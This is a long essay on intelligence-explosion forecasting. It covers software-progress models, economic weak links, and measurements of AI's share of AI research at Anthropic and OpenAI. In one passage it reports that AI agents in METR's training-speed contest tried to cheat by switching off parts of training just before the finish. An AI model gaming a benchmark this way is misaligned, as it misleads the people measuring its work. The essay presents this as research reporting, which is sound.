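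A laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new algorithm halves the computation a model needs, the same chips can train that model in half the time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that training time has to halve whenever software progress becomes twice as fast. If progress became 16 times as fast, a three-month training run would have to shrink to under six days, using up four doublings of efficiency. In their rough median case of accelerating progress, software has to double five times before its pace doubles once. Shortening the training runs to match takes a sixth doubling, which hardly changes their forecasts.

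This is a good answer for training, but other parts of the delay may be harder to shorten. For example, a company might want to watch a new model for a week before trusting it with research. With a reproduction number of 2, the effects of a gain could then double at most once a week. That is too slow for an explosion in hours, but it is still extremely fast and leaves room for an explosion in months.

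### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI fully automates research at one company. For every human researcher, the company runs 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. Its stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software. The results depend mainly on three inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
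|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Return to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Research initially speeds up by much less than the 900-fold increase in thinking. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research only 5.5-fold, because computing power does not increase. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8, because they also duplicate some of one another's work, so the total speed-up is 15-fold. In a survey, five AI researchers guessed that such systems would make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster. Their average answer corresponds to about 10 times for software alone, but their separate estimates for each source of speed-up implied 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median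 of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements. Their caution seems right, since nobody has seen a laboratory like this.

For the return to research, they start from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and correct it several times:

1. They double it to 2.8, because better algorithms make AI more capable as well as cheaper to run.
2. They raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training run.
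3. They lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger hardware.
5. They lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before AI can automate research.

Without the first correction, the return would already be below 1 after the fourth step. That correction rests on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for a threefold error in either direction and conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.

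They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In the results, a "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall rate. They attribute half of that progress to software and half to more computing power, so three such years require six years' worth of software progress.

| AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
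| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Six years of progress would roughly match the effect of training with a million times as much computation. Using estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this much progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. Their research ability would be extraordinary, but it's hard to say whether they would be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

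All these probabilities assume that AI has already fully automated research, and that nobody pauses to understand the results or check that the systems are safe. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If the true value is lower, a shortage of experiments could stop the acceleration much sooner.

Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Some of their simplifications, such as a fixed supply of chips, make the forecast too cautious, while others make it too dramatic. For example, the forecast leaves out that AI arriving gradually would use up many easy improvements before it could automate everything. But when they modelled a gradual arrival, with inputs adjusted for the earlier start, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%, and the chance of three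 years' progress stayed at about 60%.

Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Bostrom considered it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

### Where are the limits of software?

There is a limit to how efficient software can become, since no program will ever make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist. To estimate how far away that limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with human learning. They assume that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, so thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they estimate that the gap is between 100-fold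 and a million-fold.

They also think people learn far less efficiently than is physically possible. People spend much of their lives on things unrelated to their work, and their teachers and textbooks could be better. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and people have to share what they know through language, while AI systems might exchange their internal states directly. Davidson and Houlden guess a range for each factor and multiply the ranges. After lowering the top of the resulting range to avoid counting gains twice, they estimate that the limits are another 10^4 to 10^10 times beyond human learning.

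Altogether, software could then become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient. The cost of reaching GPT-2's level fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and even the low figure is over a thousand times that. Davidson and Houlden say this part of their analysis involves a fair amount of guesswork. The comparison with the brain is a reason to expect large gains, but the brain's efficiency may come from features that chips can't copy, including circuits that evolved together with its learning methods.

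Software progress would stop accelerating well before software reached its limits. In the model, each doubling of software lowers the return to research by the same amount, until the return reaches zero at the limit. Doublings start to slow earlier, once the return falls below 1.

| Return at the start | Share of the distance covered before doublings slow down | Years' worth of progress by then, if the limit is 11 years' worth away |
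|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 7.9 |

In their median case, therefore, acceleration stops after less than two years' worth of progress. Progress continues, and is still much faster than today's because of the initial speed-up. They assume that returns fall steadily, and say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

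A new approach to AI could move the limit. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number falls in proportion to the remaining distance if AI's help with research stays equally strong. A reproduction number that starts at 3 falls to 1.5 halfway to the limit and to 1 after two thirds of the way. If researchers then discover an approach whose limit is twice as far from the starting point, the remaining distance becomes four times as long, the reproduction number rises from 1 to 4, and acceleration begins again.

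An explosion might come as several bursts with slower periods between them. Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require either a 10^30-fold gain in efficiency or a major new approach, and they consider the new approach more likely. But we can't use past efficiency trends to predict when someone will find one, or whether AI systems would find it sooner than human researchers.

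### Getting better at algorithms but not at everything

AI that improves algorithms faster and faster won't necessarily get better at running a hospital, where nobody can try a thousand policies at once. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating the narrow capability AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capability it needs to do useful work in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Algorithmic progress can therefore accelerate while broad capability does not, if each gain in efficiency adds less to broad capability than the one before.

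Growth in broad capability can slow down even as progress in algorithms speeds up. Suppose the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency has an elasticity of 1.3 to the level already reached, so algorithms accelerate. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the response of broad capability to further efficiency by 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues show that broad capability accelerates only if the two elasticities, here 1.3 and −0.4, add up to more than 1. They add up to 0.9, so its growth slows down. A shortage of data about practical work could have this effect.

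They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still solve old problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials, while progress in less tidy fields remained slow. It might also become broad. For example, AI trying only to raise its score on a benchmark might discover a way for models to learn from a few examples on the job, which would help with almost any work.

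### What explosive economic growth requires

American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean growth about ten times faster, or growth that keeps accelerating.

In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed when AI could cause explosive growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods. Normally an economy can build more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do every job, it could build workers too. With the same knowledge, twice as many machines and workers would produce twice as much. The larger research workforce would also add knowledge, so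 output would more than double, and investing it would bring the next doubling sooner.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2023 review that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was not justified. Their condition is much stronger than automating AI research, because it includes building houses and caring for patients.

William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching economic singularity in a 2021 paper and concluded that one was not near. One of his tests was whether a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital, as it should if machines are replacing labour. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, a change in the expected direction. However, this rise would be a poor early warning. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulations, economies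 that eventually explode and economies that never do grow almost identically for about 75 years.

### How a few slow tasks limit output

The bottlenecks of a whole economy are the tasks that machines can't speed up, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1. If machines do some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

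(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of spending that those tasks account for at the start.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of the economy) | 1.01 times the output | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (a rough figure for all work done by thinking) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
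| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main calculations. Even infinitely good AI for all thinking work would then make the economy only about a fifth larger. But the figures in the table depend heavily on σ and on the assumption that nothing else changes. If all the workers and machines freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, automating a third of the economy at a σ of 0.3 would raise output by 78% instead of 19%, and automating 95% would raise it 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Not everyone can become a good nurse or electrician, so the true gain probably lies between the two estimates.

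*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be checking AI's work. It argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that people must oversee would prevent a singularity. This is right if "singularity" means infinite output. But the last row of the table suggests output could still rise sevenfold or much more before oversight stopped the growth.

Long-run growth depends on whether people eventually automate the last tasks. If 5% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. Past growth also depended on automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth, even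 though existing machines kept improving.

They simulated a future economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate they have across American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and can eventually do every task, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060. This second simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice America's historical rate, so its early dates aren't forecasts.

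The historical figures are also shaky, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in each period. They found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. When they halved ChatGPT's estimates, this advantage fell to 0.1 points. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

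Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest scenario in the work it discusses, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier and growth to reach at least 30% by then. The economy doubles about every six years at 13% growth and about every two years and eight months at 30%. The disagreement is partly about how soon machines will take over the slow tasks. Past automation is weak evidence on that if AI systems start doing the research and designing the machines.

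### When would people notice?

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come late, because people have to automate the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. The journal version, *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes the same view of the next ten to twenty years, but accepts that AI itself will keep improving rapidly.

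Companies also need time to reorganise. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on the "productivity J-curve". A company that adopts a major new technology first spends heavily on training staff and changing how they work. Statistics mostly leave out the value of this investment, so measured productivity can look disappointing for years before it rises.

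AI has had little effect on the wider economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine tenths said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence against an explosion inside the laboratories, at least in its early stages, but better evidence against the economic feedback loops in which growing output pays for more chips.

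Public opposition could add to the delay. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such opposition would delay a company that needed new data centres more than one improving software on chips it already owned.

### What would count as a historic break without an explosion?

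Growth could change history without becoming infinite or even continuing to accelerate. If output per person grew by 6% a year for fifty years, people would end up about 18 times as rich, compared with 2.7 times at 2%. American growth has not come close to this in the past 150 years, so such a period would be a historic break even if growth then returned to 2%.

A break could also happen with little change in output. Thorstad's version of the hypothesis concerns whether humanity's fate comes to depend on the machines, which is a matter of power rather than income. If only one company or government made three years of progress in one year, it might gain military or political advantages that its rivals couldn't match. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that courts, regulators and elections might be too slow to respond, and that developers would have less time to find and correct AI systems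 with harmful aims.

Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but make its dangers arrive sooner. Every link in the chain must work to produce something, but breaking one may be enough to destroy it. AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to national income, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

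## What do measurements of AI's part in AI research show?

AI companies would notice an intelligence explosion long before it appeared in economic statistics, so the best evidence should come from inside them. They now publish many figures on what AI contributes to their research. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but is weak evidence that research has sped up. Trials that compare work with and without AI are stronger evidence, and the most direct check is whether new models are improving faster than before.

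### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic credits Claude with more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

How much AI coding speeds up research depends on how much of researchers' time went into writing code. If coding took 30% of a researcher's week and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would get only about 1.4 times as much done, unless AI also helped with the other 70%. People also have to check the code AI writes, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

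The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the gain must still be large. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model he tried. In one common formula, if coding counts for 40% of a researcher's output and nothing else changes, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3.

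The assumption about the lines is the weak point, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that they would not otherwise have tried, and this code is presumably worth less per line. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

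Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work is risky. The rise is probably too large for errors of judgement to explain all of it. But AI could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute less than a quarter of the progress, because it may be leading the tasks that matter least.

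### What do staff say about their own productivity?

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much, and Cunningham and colleagues used this figure to estimate the strength of the feedback. By October, staff with access to the best internal model reported a roughly 12-fold gain, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

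Both figures are probably too high. Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The 12-fold figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports that METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and the level of detail of its questions.

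Technical workers in general report smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, possibly because they knew how often people overestimate AI's benefit. METR also took an early look at what respondents had published and found signs that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

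OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own") reports 101 respondents. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. That is far below fourfold, let alone twelvefold. The figure is still a guess, and if respondents expected to fall back on older agents, the total benefit of AI would be larger than it suggests.

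If staff account for a third of a company's total research effort, as in the earlier calculation, even a real 12-fold gain for each person would raise that total only about 2.3-fold.

### What happens in controlled trials?

A randomised trial avoids these problems, because the experimenters time the work instead of asking people how fast it felt. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

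Coding agents have improved so much since the trial that its result is now poor evidence about how much AI helps, but it is still good evidence that people misjudge their own gains. Respondents to METR's later survey recalled a 1.3-fold gain in the value of their work at about the time of the trial. They were different people answering a different question, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason to discount the survey.

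METR tried to follow up the trial with newer tools but met two problems. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that some developers now rely on AI so much that they won't do tasks without it. They presumably benefit most from AI, so a trial that leaves them out would underestimate the gain. Timing a task has also become harder because people work differently. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and it is unclear how much of such a person's day to count toward any one task. METR believes the gains have grown but says it can't measure them reliably with this design.

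### What can AI do by itself?

When OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September 2026, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed human help. OpenAI later estimated how often its agents succeeded without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

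The rates vary greatly with the kind of work:

| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if staff now give agents harder problems, and overstate it if staff have learned to pick tasks that agents are good at.

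Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. We can't conclude that its agents are better, because the two companies' tasks differ and Anthropic uses another copy of Claude to judge whether a session succeeded without corrections.

OpenAI's specialists said people still supplied most of the important ideas behind two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some of those who worked on pretraining had developed solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

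In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked 129 moments at which the researcher was about to go off course. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge (again a copy of Claude) preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% therefore doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but the improvement from model to model is still informative because every model faced the same moments.

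METR used the public training-speed contest that Cunningham and Shetty discuss to compare AI agents with people in terms of money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its measure, the *expenditure horizon*, as the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record.

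The agents started from a program that volunteers had already made extremely fast, and each run could cost up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from nothing to $3,300, a tiny fraction of the roughly $250,000 worth of work that people have put into the contest. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but considered most of them only adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

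In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that is harder to score. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in the contest, where agents carried out experiments competently and seldom had an original idea.

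However, companies have released stronger models since both tests. In the contest, agents went from no progress to a small gain within about a year. Neither test measured what people achieve with AI's help, although laboratories mostly use AI that way. METR thinks a person who used agents wisely should do better than either people or agents working alone, but nobody has tested this in the contest.

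### Is AI improving faster than before?

If AI is speeding up research, new models should improve faster, unless the problems are getting harder just as quickly. The public record shows little sign of faster improvement since 2024. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the ECI, has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The gap is small and may only reflect differences between the two versions.

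The time horizons that METR measures for AI models have started growing faster. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Anthropic says the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as a rise from about 3.3-fold a year to tenfold. But its author expects growth to slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If growth sped up because companies put more computing power into a promising new method, AI need not have caused it.

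Anthropic's own examples do not show continuing acceleration. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It rose 22-fold in the first year but only eightfold in the second. The trend is hard to follow further because METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

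The writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). In OpenAI's newer figures, unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which weakens his interpretation to the extent that the mix of tasks stayed the same. His case is stronger for the public ECI, which has continued to rise at roughly the same pace as before.

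The best evidence against him comes from the 11-week study mentioned earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on staff, computing power and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

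On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of error, METR concluded that Anthropic's pace of progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. That figure is compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

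The estimated speed-up has risen with newer models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the Opus 5.5 card put the overall speed-up at 1.5-fold or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at about 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

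The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

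Catching up could also explain some of the gap. Suppose the industry's best score rises by 15 points a year, and a company that has always been 8 points behind catches up in one year. The company gains 23 points that year, about 1.5 times its old pace, even though the industry's best models are improving no faster than before.

The index may also exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the questions either.

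Anthropic's research has probably sped up, and AI is probably the main reason, but a 1.3-fold gain is much less remarkable than a threefold one. If the speed-up is real, the public ECI should start rising faster than 14 points a year as Anthropic releases its newer models, unless the company was just catching up.

Even a doubled pace would not show that progress could sustain itself. If the company kept adding people and chips, feedback at half the strength needed for self-sustaining progress could eventually double the pace. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

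### What could laboratories publish?

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share and that would help to estimate the strength of the feedback. The most useful items are these:

| Data to publish | What we could estimate from it |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI, year by year | How fast research effort is growing, and therefore the return to research |
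| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How strongly research effort responds to AI capability |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems, at several budgets | Whether AI's contribution runs out as spending rises |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of model | Whether progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips |

Most of these are totals or averages, and competitors would probably learn less from them than from the details Anthropic redacted. Companies have already published some related figures. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month, and that a tenth of researchers used $23,000 or more. The average must be at least $3,260 a day, or about $800,000 over 250 working days, which could be comparable to a researcher's pay. But running the agents presumably costs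 OpenAI less than the list price. We also don't know what OpenAI spends on experiments, so we still can't tell what share of its research budget goes to running AI, which is the figure missing from the earlier estimate based on spending.

How strongly research effort responds to AI capability is the hardest quantity to infer from totals, and Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of what extra capability adds. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, with the same computing power for both groups. Both groups would have AI, so developers who refuse to work without it could still take part. The trial would also need a reliable way to score research, which is difficult when results take months. But the effect in question is large. If the return to research is 1, about four months of progress at the public pace would have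 to double the research done for the feedback to reach the threshold.

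## How should the chance of an intelligence explosion be estimated?

Nobody has measured the feedback between AI and AI research well enough to tell whether it will cause an intelligence explosion, so estimating the probability means combining weak evidence with judgement. The usual method starts with a *prior*, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it. We can choose a prior by asking how often similar things have happened, but an intelligence explosion resembles more than one kind of thing, and the comparisons suggest very different priors.

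### Other technologies or the whole economy?

If we compare AI with other technologies, the prior probability of an intelligence explosion is low. In farming, drug research and chip-making, keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research. None of these fields accelerated for long without extra people and money.

The history of the world economy gives a higher prior. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) compiled estimates of world output over 12,000 years, from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The economy doubled faster as it grew, so exponential growth fits these figures badly, but a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 fits them well. On that curve, each doubling takes about a third of the time left before 2047.

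To allow for plagues, wars and luck, Roodman then built a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy but also varies at random. After he fitted it to the data, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes was one in 10^69. That figure allows for random events and for errors in fitting the model, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

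Roodman illustrates the mechanism with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose investment doubles all four in a generation. Twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, investment is four times as large, which raises each of the four from 2 to 6 and output to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

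The last two centuries fit the model less well. Roodman fitted it to the data up to a given year and compared the next figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of those predictions, so the industrial revolution looks like a break with the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The 2047 curve implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019 and more than 8% in 2026, but output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

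There are several other objections. The early figures are partly guesswork, and because most people lived near subsistence until 1800, the figures mainly show that population growth accelerated. That growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, which is why von Foerster's 1960 curve failed. Roodman also points out that new ideas take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but not very large output. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the boom in his simulation turned into a collapse.

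Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for why growth accelerated for so long and has recently been steady. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children, so labour stopped growing with output. In the most advanced economies, output per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years.

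If companies could turn output into AI workers, as societies once turned food into people, the old feedback between output and the number of workers could return. Roodman's data give some support to that claim, but they don't show whether AI will be able to replace workers. An explosion in output is also not the same as an explosion in intelligence.

### What do extraordinary claims require?

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence depends on this choice of comparison, because he calls a claim extraordinary when it has a low prior. We can measure the strength of evidence by how much more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. The table shows the resulting probability for three invented priors.

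| Prior | Evidence 3 times as likely if the claim is true | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |
| 30% | 56% | 81% | 98% |

Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence as strong as that in the last column just to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 30% can get there with much weaker evidence.

People who are unsure which comparison is right can average the priors. Someone who gives three quarters of the weight to other technologies, with a prior of 1%, and a quarter to the world economy, with a prior of 30%, gets an average of about 8%. Nearly all of that comes from the world economy, the comparison they trust less. So a very low prior requires confidence that the economy's history is irrelevant, which is hard to justify when AI might restore the feedback that drove the economy's growth.

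The evidence so far is not very strong by this measure. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled might be only two or three times as likely if an explosion is coming than if one is not, since feedback too weak to cause an explosion could also double the pace.

### Multiplying the steps

Another method is to list the conditions for an explosion and multiply their probabilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists most of them. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This is a weaker claim than Thorstad's, because it doesn't require machines to end up as far beyond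 us as we are beyond mice.

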